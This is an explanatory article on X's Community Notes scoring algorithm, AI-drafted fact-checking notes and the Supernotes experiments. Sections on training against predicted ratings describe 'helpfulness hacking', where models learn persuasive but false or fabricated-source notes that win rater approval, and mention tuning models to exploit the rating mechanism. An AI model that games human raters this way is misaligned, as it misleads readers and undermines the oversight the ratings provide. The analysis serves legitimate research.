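# AI-drafted fact-checking notes judged by human raters across viewpoints

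## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes is the crowd-sourced fact-checking system of X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts that may mislead, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, X has also let automated accounts that run on language models propose notes, but people still rate them. How well this arrangement can work depends a good deal on which kinds of notes the rating system favors.

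Twitter launched the programme in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with a small group of users in the United States. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, the programme took its present name in November 2022, when notes first appeared on the main feed. It expanded to the rest of the world in stages over the next two years. YouTube, TikTok and Meta have since started similar programmes. X publishes both the scoring code and the ratings, so outsiders can recompute the scores.

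### From proposal to status

Contributors need an account that has been active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the programme's first four years. New contributors can only rate notes. Their score rises when their rating of a note matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Once their score reaches 5, they can also write notes on any post. Ordinary users can request a note, and when enough of them request one for the same post, X alerts the writers with the best records.

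At first, only participants in the programme can see a proposed note. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their rating, such as biased language. The scoring algorithm converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0 and uses them to give the note one of three statuses. Every note starts as "Needs More Ratings". If it becomes "Currently Rated Helpful" (CRH in the data), everyone on X can see it. Notes that raters reject become "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (CRNH).

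Most notes never leave their starting status. In a study that ran from November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker (2026), *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, collected 1,332 notes by human writers. About 18% had helpful status, 4% had not-helpful status, and roughly 78% were undecided. Users had already flagged the posts as doubtful, so these figures may not hold for all notes on X.

The official labels include the word "currently" because a note's status can change as the algorithm rescores it with new ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. The note gained helpful status after about three hours. The account Shadow of Ezra then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate it not helpful, and about a day later the note was back at "needs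 more ratings". This sequence does not prove that the appeal caused the change, but the article reports at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

### The rating model

An early version of Birdwatch required a supermajority, so a note passed if 84% of its ratings were helpful. But the people who rate a note are not a representative sample. They mostly come across notes while reading their own feeds, so an author's followers are much more likely to rate notes on that author's posts. Whichever side has more raters can therefore decide whether a note passes.

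A team at Twitter, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the supermajority with a method they class as bridging, meaning that it selects what people who usually disagree both approve, instead of what a majority approves. On its help page X still gives the rule in those terms: enough contributors "from different points of view" must rate the note as helpful. The mathematics comes from recommender systems. It takes a huge and mostly empty table, with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and tries to account for the ratings in it with a handful of numbers per rater and per note. The predicted rating is

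r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful. The second, i_u, is the leniency of the particular rater (the u stands for user). Someone who marks nearly everything helpful has a high i_u, so one more "helpful" from that person gives the model little information. The last term is the product of the rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n, which place the rater and the note on the main axis of disagreement. The product is positive when the two lie on the same side and negative when they lie on opposite sides, so it captures approval or rejection that comes from viewpoint. The note intercept i_n, or helpfulness score, is the approval that neither general leniency nor viewpoint explains, and X ranks notes by this number alone.

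Nobody enters anyone's politics. The algorithm learns the factors from past ratings, by picking the values for all raters and notes together that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (actual rating − r)² + 0.15·(μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03·(f_u² + f_n²)

The first part of the equation is the prediction error over all ratings. The other two are penalties on large values, added up over the raters and notes. The penalty on an intercept is five times the penalty on a factor of the same size. Wojcik and his co-authors chose this ratio so that viewpoint explains as much of the ratings as it can before anything is attributed to a note's general appeal. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes members of X's Community Notes team, gives the same equation as the core of the later system.

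An example with invented numbers shows what this does. Suppose raters fall into two camps, with rater factors of +1 and −1. All are equally lenient (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.5. Twenty people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with factor +1 | 18, all "helpful" | 10, all "helpful" |
| Raters with factor −1 | 2, both "not helpful" | 10, all "helpful" |
| Share of helpful ratings | 90% | 100% |
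| Note factor f_n | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness score i_n | 0 | 0.5 |

Both notes would have passed the old 84% rule. To fit the ratings of note A, the equation has to give 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second. That means 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0, and the only solution is f_n = 0.5 with i_n = 0. Viewpoint accounts for everything, and eighteen approving votes leave note A with a helpfulness score of zero. For note B the equation has to give 1 in both camps. A note factor would push the two predictions apart, so it must be zero, and the whole surplus of 0.5 goes into i_n. (The table leaves the penalties out; they would shift these values a little.)

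The penalties matter more if the two dissenters never see note A, so that eighteen people from one camp have approved it and nobody has objected. To fit these ratings, i_n + f_n only has to be about 0.5, and any split between the two fits equally well. Because the intercept is penalized five times as heavily, the total penalty is smallest when five sixths of the amount goes into the factor, which leaves i_n at roughly 0.08. Unanimous approval from one side therefore raises i_n very little until someone from the other side agrees.

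Wojcik and colleagues scored only notes with at least five ratings. They gave a note helpful status if its score, i_n, was at least 0.40 and not-helpful status if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. Most notes in their data were strongly polarised, but those with the highest and lowest scores tended to have factors near zero, as the example suggests.

The published procedure runs the calculation twice. The first run gives each note a provisional status. The algorithm then drops raters whose early ratings matched those statuses less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had scored badly, and fits the model again on the remaining raters. In the 2022 data, this removed roughly half of the raters and half of the ratings. The filter is somewhat circular, since agreement with the first result determines whose ratings count in the second, but it keeps careless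 raters from moving the final scores.

In practice, the axis lines up with American politics, and Li and Bakker read negative rater factors as left-leaning and positive ones as right-leaning. The choice of sign is arbitrary, since flipping the sign of every factor changes no prediction, as Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. The model has only one axis because a second one, tested in 2022, lowered the error on ratings held back for testing only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. No term in the equation represents whether a note is true. The model measures approval across viewpoints, so accuracy affects the result only to the extent that raters care about it and can recognise it.

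The evidence that bridging picks better notes than the supermajority rule did is decent but thinner than it first appears. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. Democrats found the new selection about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Republicans about ten points more. But Wojcik and colleagues had used the same survey to choose among candidate algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way tends to look better than it is. Their follow-up in April 2022, with new notes, found a reduction of about 26%. It had no supermajority group for comparison, and it included some notes that scored too low for X to display, which may partly explain the smaller effect.

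### The penalty for few ratings

The penalty on i_n has a second effect, which matters for notes that arrive late. It pulls every note's score towards zero with the same force regardless of how many ratings the note has, while the pull in the other direction grows with each rating. A note with few ratings therefore gets a lower score than an equally popular note with many.

Goyal and colleagues give a formula for this. Take each rating of a note and subtract what μ, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term already explain. Add up the remainders, and divide by the number of ratings plus a constant, λ. If n is the number of ratings and y the average remainder, then

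i_n = n·y/(n + λ)

Note B in the example had y = 0.5, because all its raters gave it a 1 where the model predicted 0.5. With λ = 5, its score rises as ratings accumulate, even if every rater still gives it a 1. After 5 ratings the score is 2.5/10, or 0.25, and the note stays hidden. After 20 ratings it is 10/25, or 0.40, which is just enough for helpful status. After 100 it would be about 0.48.

Community Notes does use a threshold of about 0.40, but the λ of 5 is made up to keep the arithmetic simple. With λ at 0.15, the penalty published in 2022, the same formula would give 0.49 after only five ratings. The formula therefore shows the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size on X, where the algorithm estimates values for raters, notes and viewpoints together.

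Li and Bakker rescored a set of notes using only the ratings of people who had rated every note on the same post, which left about eight ratings per note. Under 2% of the human-written notes then reached helpful status, compared with 18% in the full data. The comparison is rough because the smaller set covered fewer posts, but the researchers attribute the drop to the loss of ratings.

Wojcik and his co-authors chose this caution because they thought showing a bad note was worse than withholding a good one, given the risks to users and to Twitter's reputation. The same shrinkage also applies to raters, where it makes the model less cautious. A new rater's factor starts close to zero, so the model treats a partisan newcomer as neutral, and approval from neutral raters is what raises a note's score. Goyal and his co-authors regard this as a weakness that an organised group could exploit.

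They also object that the model weights all raters equally after adjusting for viewpoint. Their alternative weights each person by an estimate of how closely their ratings follow the quality of notes. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, it needed 26–40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on heavily viewed posts. Accuracy here can only mean agreement with the scores that the full set of ratings produces, because no independent measure of a note's quality exists. X has also been changing the scoring. In November 2025, after critics had complained that notes appear too slowly, it announced a pilot of a new way of combining ratings, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

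### The shortage of visible notes

In a randomised test by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw a note under a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it than people from whom Twitter withheld the note. Later work reviewed by Mohammadi and colleagues found that reposts fall by nearly 50% once a post carries a note. But notes take about 15 hours to appear on average, and by then the post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

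Most posts with a proposed note never have one reach helpful status. Mohammadi and her co-authors cite a 2024 analysis by De and colleagues that puts the share at 91%. The same paper also says that 12.5% of such posts did have a note reach helpful status, so the two figures add up to 103.5% instead of 100%. Notes can lose the status after gaining it, so one figure may count posts that ever had a helpful note and the other posts that still had one, but this is a guess. On either figure, readers saw no note on at least 87% of the posts for which volunteers had written one.

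Many proposed notes are rightly kept from view because they are poor or one-sided, or because they argue that the post needs no note. But accurate notes also go unseen, which is harder to defend. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that 74% of the accurate notes it examined on the 2024 US presidential election never became visible. Other research in the same review finds that accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status the more polarising their subject is. Wojcik and colleagues had anticipated this problem: a method that requires some agreement across camps may have nothing to show where the camps agree on nothing, and in the extreme case it would work well only on trivial topics. Raters add to the problem when they mark down notes because of who seems to have written them. In simulations on more than 15,000 artificial datasets, a small fraction of such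 raters was enough to keep helpful notes from ever appearing.

Slowness and scarcity also reinforce each other. A note that arrives after attention to a post has faded gets fewer ratings, which lowers its score. One study in the review found that only 13.5% of the notes that eventually reached helpful status were in place by the time their post reached its half-life.

AI drafting is supposed to fill this gap. A language model can write a note within minutes of a request. It can also write many versions of the same note, and researchers have tried to select the one that raters on both sides are most likely to approve. More notes alone would not help much, because so many already lack a decision. To help, a draft has to come early enough to collect ratings, or be worded so that people who dislike each other's politics accept it. The same volunteers still have to read and rate it.

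## The case for letting AI draft while people judge

When X announced in July 2025 that language models could write notes, Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product, called the plan "AI helping humans, with humans deciding" (Booth, 2025, *Experts warn X's AI fact-checkers could fuel misinformation*). Li and colleagues make the full argument in a paper released with the pilot. Three of the paper's nine authors, including Coleman, work on Community Notes at X, so it is partly X's case for its own product, though it also discusses the risks fairly openly.

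Professional fact-checking is slow and limited in scale, and much of the public doesn't trust it. Community Notes avoids this distrust by showing a note only after people who usually disagree have approved it, so readers don't need to trust whoever wrote it. If the trust comes from that approval, a language model can write notes too, provided it never rates them. Human and machine drafts enter one pool and go through the same rating process.

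One premise is that language models can research a claim, compare sources and write a short neutral summary, as human note writers do. This was still partly a forecast in 2025, but it has held up well enough that AI accounts now write a large share of visible notes.

There is less evidence for the premise about trust. Li and colleagues assert that trust comes from the evaluators, but they don't test this. A 2024 experiment found that people trust notes more than generic warnings that a post is misleading. But in the X team's paper *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how notes address the particular post. That is a feature of the notes' content, which would be the same whoever approved them.

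Political theory offers better support. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that voting makes people's equality concrete because each voter determines how their own preference counts. An AI system that infers preferences from text assigns weights that nobody can easily inspect. Rating a note is like voting in that the rater picks the answer. It is less equal than voting because some ratings count more than others, but outsiders can check the result.

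The weakest premise is that raters can judge what machines write, in the quantities in which machines write it.

### Rating at machine volume

A note effectively needs about ten ratings to reach helpful status, according to Miller and colleagues. Suppose volunteers give 100,000 ratings a day (an invented figure). Each of 5,000 drafts would then get 20 on average. If AI writers raise the number of drafts to 20,000, the average falls to five, and most notes stay undecided however good they are. The penalty for few ratings also lowers the scores of notes still in contention. Adding drafts can therefore reduce the number of notes that readers see.

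Agents of Influence's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* describes a false rumour that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Human and AI writers proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts about it. The bot's note got five ratings, and only about 2% of all the notes had helpful status when the bot's builder checked. Political disagreement probably explains part of that low share, but five ratings would rarely be enough for a note to earn helpful status on any subject.

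Li and colleagues name four risks: rater overload, persuasive but inaccurate notes, discouraged human writers, and notes that all sound the same. They propose reducing overload by having AI writers concentrate on posts that many people will see or that users have flagged. Software could also group near-identical drafts and show raters a small, varied selection. A note that raters have approved once could be reused when the same claim appears in another post. Li and colleagues are somewhat cautious about reusing notes, because a bad match would put a note under a post where nobody had judged it. One possible safeguard is to let users vote against the match separately from the note.

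These measures would probably reduce the load. X already limits how many notes an AI account may submit, and its own AI writer deletes drafts that are doing badly. But with each measure, software determines part of what raters see. Booth reports a worse possibility, raised by Andy Dudfield of the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, that overburdened reviewers might stop considering drafts carefully, which would leave AI in effective control of the whole process.

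### Training on predicted ratings

Another way to save raters' time is to send them better drafts. Li and colleagues propose training models to write these through what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It adapts a standard technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a "reward model" to predict those people's preferences, then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The comparisons often come from a small group of labellers, whereas Community Notes has a much larger public record of ratings, which also shows where raters disagree.

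The procedure would run as follows:

1. Developers train a reward model on past notes and ratings, so that it can predict how different kinds of rater would rate a given note.
2. The language model drafts a note, and the reward model predicts a rating of it from each kind of rater.
3. The developers combine these predicted ratings into an expected i_n, the helpfulness score that the draft would get if the predictions were right.
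4. They use the expected i_n as the reward, which makes the language model more likely to write notes like the high-scoring drafts.
5. Real raters judge the notes that the model submits, and their ratings become new training data.

The third step matters most when one camp is larger than the other. Suppose four fifths of raters have a factor of +1 and the rest have −1. The reward model predicts that draft A will get an average rating of 0.9 from the larger camp and 0.3 from the smaller one, while draft B will get 0.7 from both. Across all raters, A averages 0.78 and B 0.70, so a model trained on average approval would learn to write like A. With μ at 0.5 and the penalties left out, the rating equation gives an expected i_n of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, so a model trained on this reward would learn to write like B instead.

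This was a proposal in 2025. X has since trained a version of its Grok model on data about which notes people found helpful, and that version now writes notes on the platform.

### What selection does to the best draft

The reward is a prediction of quality, so choosing the drafts with the highest reward favours those whose quality is overestimated. We can estimate the size of this effect with a simple mathematical model. Suppose each draft has a true quality Q and a predicted score S = Q + E, where E is the prediction error. Q and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer generates 100 drafts and submits the one with the highest S.

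Since the variances add, S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* puts the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws at 5.015 standard deviations. By symmetry the highest lies half of that, about 2.51, above the mean. The winning draft therefore has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or roughly 3.55. To see how much of this is quality, take the share of the variance in S that comes from Q:

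E[Q | S] = S · Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)) = S/2

So the winner's true quality is about 1.77 standard deviations above average, and the other 1.77 is error.

| Number of drafts | Winner's predicted score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Selection still helps, because a draft picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, but the next ninety drafts add less quality than the first ten. A better predictor also helps. If the standard deviation of its error were halved, the draft selected from 100 would have a quality of about 2.24 and an error of 0.56.

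Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in a different task, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test. When the test had 16 questions and the models chose from about four rewrites, retesting on fresh questions showed that the top-scoring rewrite kept between 1% and 51% of its apparent advantage over the average rewrite. A formula of the same kind predicted that share fairly well, with an average error of 6.4 percentage points.

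How much the error matters for Community Notes depends on whether real raters share it. If Q is the helpfulness score that raters would actually give, then the error E is the reward model's mistake. Raters like the note less than the model predicted, so it stays hidden and some ratings are wasted. In this case, human rating works like a test on fresh questions, and having AI draft while people judge does what its supporters want.

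Now suppose Q is how accurate and informative the note is. E then includes whatever wins approval without making the note truer, such as a confident tone or an impressive-looking source. The reward model learned to reward these things because real raters respond to them. Human votes won't reliably remove an error that the voters share, and training on those votes may amplify it.

The model may also overstate the benefit of selection, because in it more selection always improves quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which optimising harder for a predicted reward eventually lowered the reward that the researchers treated as true. Rare but enormous errors can cause such a decline, although independent, normally distributed errors cannot. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law,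 maximising the measure can work against the goal. A fabricated source that convinces nearly everyone might be such an error.

### Persuasion, sameness and the human writers

Li and colleagues foresee the problem of shared error and call it "helpfulness hacking". They expect that models optimised for helpfulness scores may become good at writing false notes that seem neutral and well sourced, and that stronger models could assemble plausible evidence for almost any claim. Crude mistakes are less of a worry. Columbia Journalism Review found an AI note about an event in September 2025 that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, an error most raters could correct from memory.

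The proposed remedy is to give raters their own AI help. In one version, two models debate a note. One checks whether the sources say what the note claims, looks for counter-evidence and attacks the reasoning, while the other defends the note. The rater then decides between them. AI safety researchers call this scalable oversight, meaning structured help that lets people supervise systems faster or more fluent than they are. The paper concedes that the assistants could make the same mistakes as the note writers. A volunteer who would have read one short note must also read the debate, so the remedy for persuasion could worsen the overload unless raters use it only on doubtful notes.

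Sameness follows more directly from the reward. If the highest expected i_n goes to notes that nobody minds, training will push every draft towards a style the paper describes as "optimally inoffensive". The paper suggests rewarding novelty as well, so that an unusual style, framing or line of research can raise a draft's reward. But a reward model is likely to be least reliable on drafts that differ from the notes it was trained on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolation, where behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range, and treats it as a separate problem from the ordinary error in the calculation above. Novel drafts would therefore need real ratings before anyone trusted their predicted scores, and the system is short of ratings.

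Human writers might also lose interest once most posts already have a competent AI note. Li and colleagues worry that some raters could leave with them. They propose AI "co-pilots" that find sources, suggest a first draft or polish the wording, although they admit that this could also make human writers' style more uniform. A co-pilot makes writing easier, but it gives no one a reason to write a note that already exists. Human writers would probably have most left to do on breaking news and niche subjects, where Li and colleagues expect them to keep an advantage. In June 2026, 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

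### Who writes the drafts

Critics of the plan also reject the claim that the writer's identity hardly matters. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust because people saw it as less legitimate. It also cites evidence that this loss of trust appears where readers believe that some texts come from AI and others don't, as in a pool of human and machine notes. But *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) points to a 2024 experiment in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text. Neither result settles what happens once people from opposing camps have approved the text, which is the case Li and colleagues have in mind.

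Some raters clearly care whether AI wrote a note, and they can tell because X labels AI notes on the rating form. In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, for which Grok writes a draft and contributors rate it and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that 4.8% of the suggestions objected to the use of AI itself. That probably understates the opposition, since people who dislike AI notes have little reason to help improve them. Who owns the model may also matter, because readers who suspect fact-checkers of taking sides can suspect the owner too. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* objects that Elon Musk, who owns X, has said he worked to make Grok "less woke".

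A more serious objection is that even if the vote is fair, the developer chooses what raters vote on. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) defines agenda-setting power as the power to set the range of possibilities open to someone else. Suppose that ten of a model's 100 drafts on a post about crime figures would win approval from both camps. One of them says only that the figure is wrong. Another adds that crime did rise, though by less than the post claims. The developer's selection rule picks one of the ten, and raters approve it without seeing the other nine. If the rule leans the same way on thousands of posts, readers get a slanted selection even though every note passed a fair vote. The developer also chooses which posts to leave alone, and raters have no draft to approve for those posts.

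The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* reports a similar concern from the Oversight Board, which fears that malicious actors could tune models to "selectively frame evidence or exploit the rating mechanism" while the notes still look neutral. AI writers can also adapt to the ratings without any bad intent. X restricts those whose notes too rarely reach helpful status, so the bot that Agents of Influence describes has begun to write about health as well as elections. Its notes on harmless questions, such as what causes body odour, do well.

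Li and colleagues argue that competition can make up for the models' shortcomings. People can still write about whatever the models neglect, and anyone can run a rival AI writer through an open interface. This is a good argument if there are many independent rivals, but so far the supply is concentrated. The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

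Raters could also regain some influence by asking for changes to a draft, as they can with Collaborative Notes, but there the drafting system controls which requests take effect. De and colleagues used a language model to compare successive versions of notes, and estimated that the system adopted about 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgment. Leaving personal opinions out of a fact-check is defensible, but raters had no vote on which suggestions counted as opinion.

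## The Supernotes experiments: drafts chosen by predicted ratings

Raters on X see only the draft that a developer submits, so it matters a lot how the developer chooses it. The most direct test of choosing drafts by predicted approval is *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in November 2024, before the AI accounts on X existed. The researchers had a language model write 100 candidate notes for each post, predicted how real raters would vote on them, and kept the one with the best predicted score. One of the paper's four authors works on Community Notes at X. Li and colleagues later proposed using the same kind of prediction as a training reward. *Supernotes* uses it only to choose among finished drafts, so the language model doesn't learn from it.

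De and colleagues suspected that useful notes often fail because their tone alienates people on the other side, or because each note has only part of the context readers need. In one example, a post announced that Joe Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. One volunteer wrote that the president has no authority to do this, and cited the Supreme Court's ruling on student loans. Another made much the same point but opened with "He's not going to do it". A third mentioned only the administration's plan to keep medical debt out of credit reports. All three notes still needed more ratings. The system's "Supernote" combined the legal point with the credit-report plan, kept both news links and left out the dismissive opening.

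### From existing notes to candidates

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, writes the candidates. It receives the post and a selection of the existing notes, along with their ratings and the reasons raters ticked. The selection and order of the notes vary. The prompt asks for a single note that would convince people with different views. The selections include only notes that call the post misleading and have not yet received a decision.

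The model doesn't search the web and works only from notes that volunteers have already written. De and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for volunteers makes the system slower than a fully automatic one, but they expect it to introduce fewer errors. But a Supernote is limited to the information in the notes it merges, so if three volunteers repeat the same mistake, the model has nothing to correct it with.

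Software then discards candidates that break certain rules, though it doesn't check whether the notes are true. A language model checks that the wording is neutral and that the note contains no opinion or speculation. Simpler checks make sure that every link works and already appears in one of the existing notes, and that the text without links stays within 280 characters. Bad links were the most common problem, disqualifying 8% of candidates from GPT-4o-mini and 22% from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Usually GPT-4o-mini had cut off part of a link, and occasionally it had made one up. Under 2% of candidates failed for being argumentative or unclear, probably because the prompt already warns against both.

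### The simulated jury

The system scores the remaining candidates with a simulated jury. It draws contributors at random from X's public data and predicts how each would rate the candidate. Two numbers from the rating model describe each juror, the rater factor f_u and the leniency i_u. A neural network takes these two numbers and an embedding each for the post and the note, which is a list of 512 numbers that represents the text's meaning. The network uses these 1,026 numbers to calculate the probability of each of the three possible ratings. De and colleagues trained it on 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes, leaving out the pilot years before 2023.

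The network has no information about a juror's expertise or interests, so it predicts the same rating of a vaccine note from a left-leaning doctor and an equally lenient left-leaning football fan. That may be good enough for a score that corrects only for leniency and viewpoint. A bigger limitation is that real raters choose which notes to rate, while the system draws its jurors from all raters with equal probability. De and colleagues mention that the system could instead sample people who are likely to rate the particular note, or use a more polarised jury for sensitive political posts.

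The network outputs probabilities, which the system must convert into ratings. Giving each juror the most likely rating would distort the average. Suppose each of 100 jurors has a 60% chance of rating a note helpful and a 40% chance of rating it not helpful. The note would get 100 helpful votes and an average of 1, while among real raters about 60 would rate it helpful and the average would be about 0.6. A note that each juror had a 95% chance of rating helpful would also get 100 votes, so the system couldn't distinguish between the two.

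The mix of ratings on X makes this worse. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that 59.6% of ratings in X's data from June 2025 were "helpful", 37.4% "not helpful" and only 3.0% "somewhat helpful", though *Supernotes* used older data. With proportions like these, "helpful" will be the likeliest rating more often than people choose it, and "somewhat helpful" will almost never be the likeliest.

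The Supernotes system therefore draws each juror's rating at random according to the predicted probabilities. In the example, about 60 jurors would vote "helpful". This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that outcomes to which the network assigns a 60% probability occur about 60% of the time. De and colleagues found that the probabilities were calibrated. They also found that sampling significantly reduced the average gap between the predicted helpfulness scores and the scores from real ratings.

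The last step turns the jury's ratings into a helpfulness score. The system keeps μ and all the rater values fixed at what X's algorithm has already learned, and finds the i_n and f_n that best fit the new ratings. This amounts to fitting a straight line through points that each represent a juror, with the rater factor on the horizontal axis and the rating minus μ and the juror's leniency on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is f_n, and its height where the rater factor is zero is i_n. Suppose jurors at −1 average 0.1 on the vertical axis and jurors at +1 average 0.7. Then f_n is 0.3 and i_n is 0.4, which is just enough for helpful status even though the jurors at +1 like the note much more than those at −1.

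Since the fit is linear, the system could also skip the random draws and use each juror's expected rating, 0.6 in the earlier example. This would give the same score on average, without the noise. With a large jury, the noise hardly matters for any one candidate, but the system picks the highest of up to 100 scores, so the remaining noise favors drafts that happened to draw high ratings.

### Tests on past ratings

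De and colleagues first tested the network on ratings from a later period than its training data. They report an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one "helpful" rating and one rating that wasn't "helpful", the network would assign the first a higher probability of "helpful" roughly 85% of the time. The best of the simpler models, a random forest, reached 0.78.

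Errors in predicting individual raters could still add up to inaccurate note scores, so the researchers also tested the jury as a whole. Using a sample of 2,000 notes that the network had not trained on, they compared the note the jury scored highest on each post with the note that scored highest in real ratings.

| Notes on the post | Jury picked the top note | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 50% |
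| 3 | 73% | 33% |
| More than 3 | 49% | 25% or less |
| All posts | 70% | about 36% |

The jury's accuracy fell to 49% as the number of notes grew, but guessing also gets harder with more notes, and the jury still did about twice as well as chance or better. Relative to chance, it did worst with two notes, where random guessing would be right half the time.

The jury's job in the real pipeline is harder than any of these. Volunteers' notes on the same post often differ a lot in tone, sources and even whether they treat the post as wrong. But the 100 candidates all come from one model working from the same few notes, so many of them must be near-copies. No past ratings of such candidates existed, so historical data couldn't show whether the jury can choose well among them.

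### The blinded experiment

De and colleagues asked people to compare Supernotes with the best notes that volunteers had written. To approximate the moment when a platform might use the system, they froze the data for each post one hour after its third note appeared. The Supernote could draw only on the notes and ratings available by then, and it was compared with the existing note that had the highest helpfulness score at that time. They excluded posts where a note had already reached helpful status, since those posts didn't need another one. The final set was 100 recent English-language posts, all short and without video.

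The researchers recruited 42 adults in the United States through an online panel and paid them $15 an hour. Half described themselves as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts, each with two unlabelled notes below it in random order, one of which was the Supernote. Participants rated both notes on X's three-point scale, answered questions about the notes' quality and chose the more helpful one, for a total of 504 comparisons and 1,008 ratings.

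Afterwards, everyone rated ten more notes, all on US politics, that had strongly divided X's own raters by viewpoint. De and colleagues used these ratings to estimate each participant's rater factor, so that they could calculate helpfulness scores the same way X does.

| | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen as more helpful | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average rating (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.58 |
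| Average helpfulness score | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The 95% confidence interval for the preference runs from 71% to 79%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When participants had rated both notes helpful, they still chose the Supernote 68.9% of the time. They also rated the Supernotes better on clarity, coverage of the post's claims and avoiding bias, but the largest differences were in context and source quality. This fits the idea that useful information was scattered across several notes. Participants were not asked whether the notes were true.

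### From a preference to a visible note

A preference of three to one is a strong result, but it applies to a selected set of posts. De and colleagues kept a post only if their own model scored the Supernote above 0.40 and above its rival. This rule makes sense for a working system, which should publish nothing when it has nothing better to offer. But the 75.2% covers only posts where the model had already predicted that the Supernote would win, and it doesn't measure how many posts would meet that condition. The experiment also excluded posts with fewer than three notes.

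Every Supernote in the experiment had a predicted helpfulness score above 0.40, but the average score with real people was 0.32. A drop of at least 0.08 is what one would expect from the best-of-100 calculation, in which part of the winning draft's predicted score is due to error. The drop could also have other causes, since the participants were not X's raters and each note had only about five ratings, which lowers its score. If the penalty is the 0.15 published in 2022, the small number of ratings explains only about 0.01 of the drop under the shrinkage formula, which is a rough guide at best.

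The average Supernote in the experiment scored 0.32, below the threshold of 0.40, so it would have stayed hidden. The confidence interval for the average, 0.31 to 0.33, implies a standard deviation of about 0.05 across the 100 notes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, around 6% of the Supernotes scored above 0.40. The published figures are rounded, so the true share could be close to zero or as high as 15%. The rival notes averaged 0.24 with a similar spread, so they would almost never have passed.

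The comparison of 0.32 with 0.24 is also indirect, because the two averages come from different groups of raters. According to De and colleagues, the existing notes kept the values that X's algorithm had learned from public ratings. The researchers used participants' ratings of those notes to estimate each participant's leniency and viewpoint, then scored the Supernotes from the participants' ratings alone. The 75.2% is more reliable because it comes from participants choosing between two notes on the same screen, although X makes its decisions by score.

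Conditions on X are also less favourable than in the experiment. The participants were paid to read both notes on every post, and they didn't know that AI had written one of them. Volunteers on X can ignore a note, and the rating form tells them when AI wrote it. The experiment also had an even political split, whereas the people who rate a note on X may come mostly from one side.

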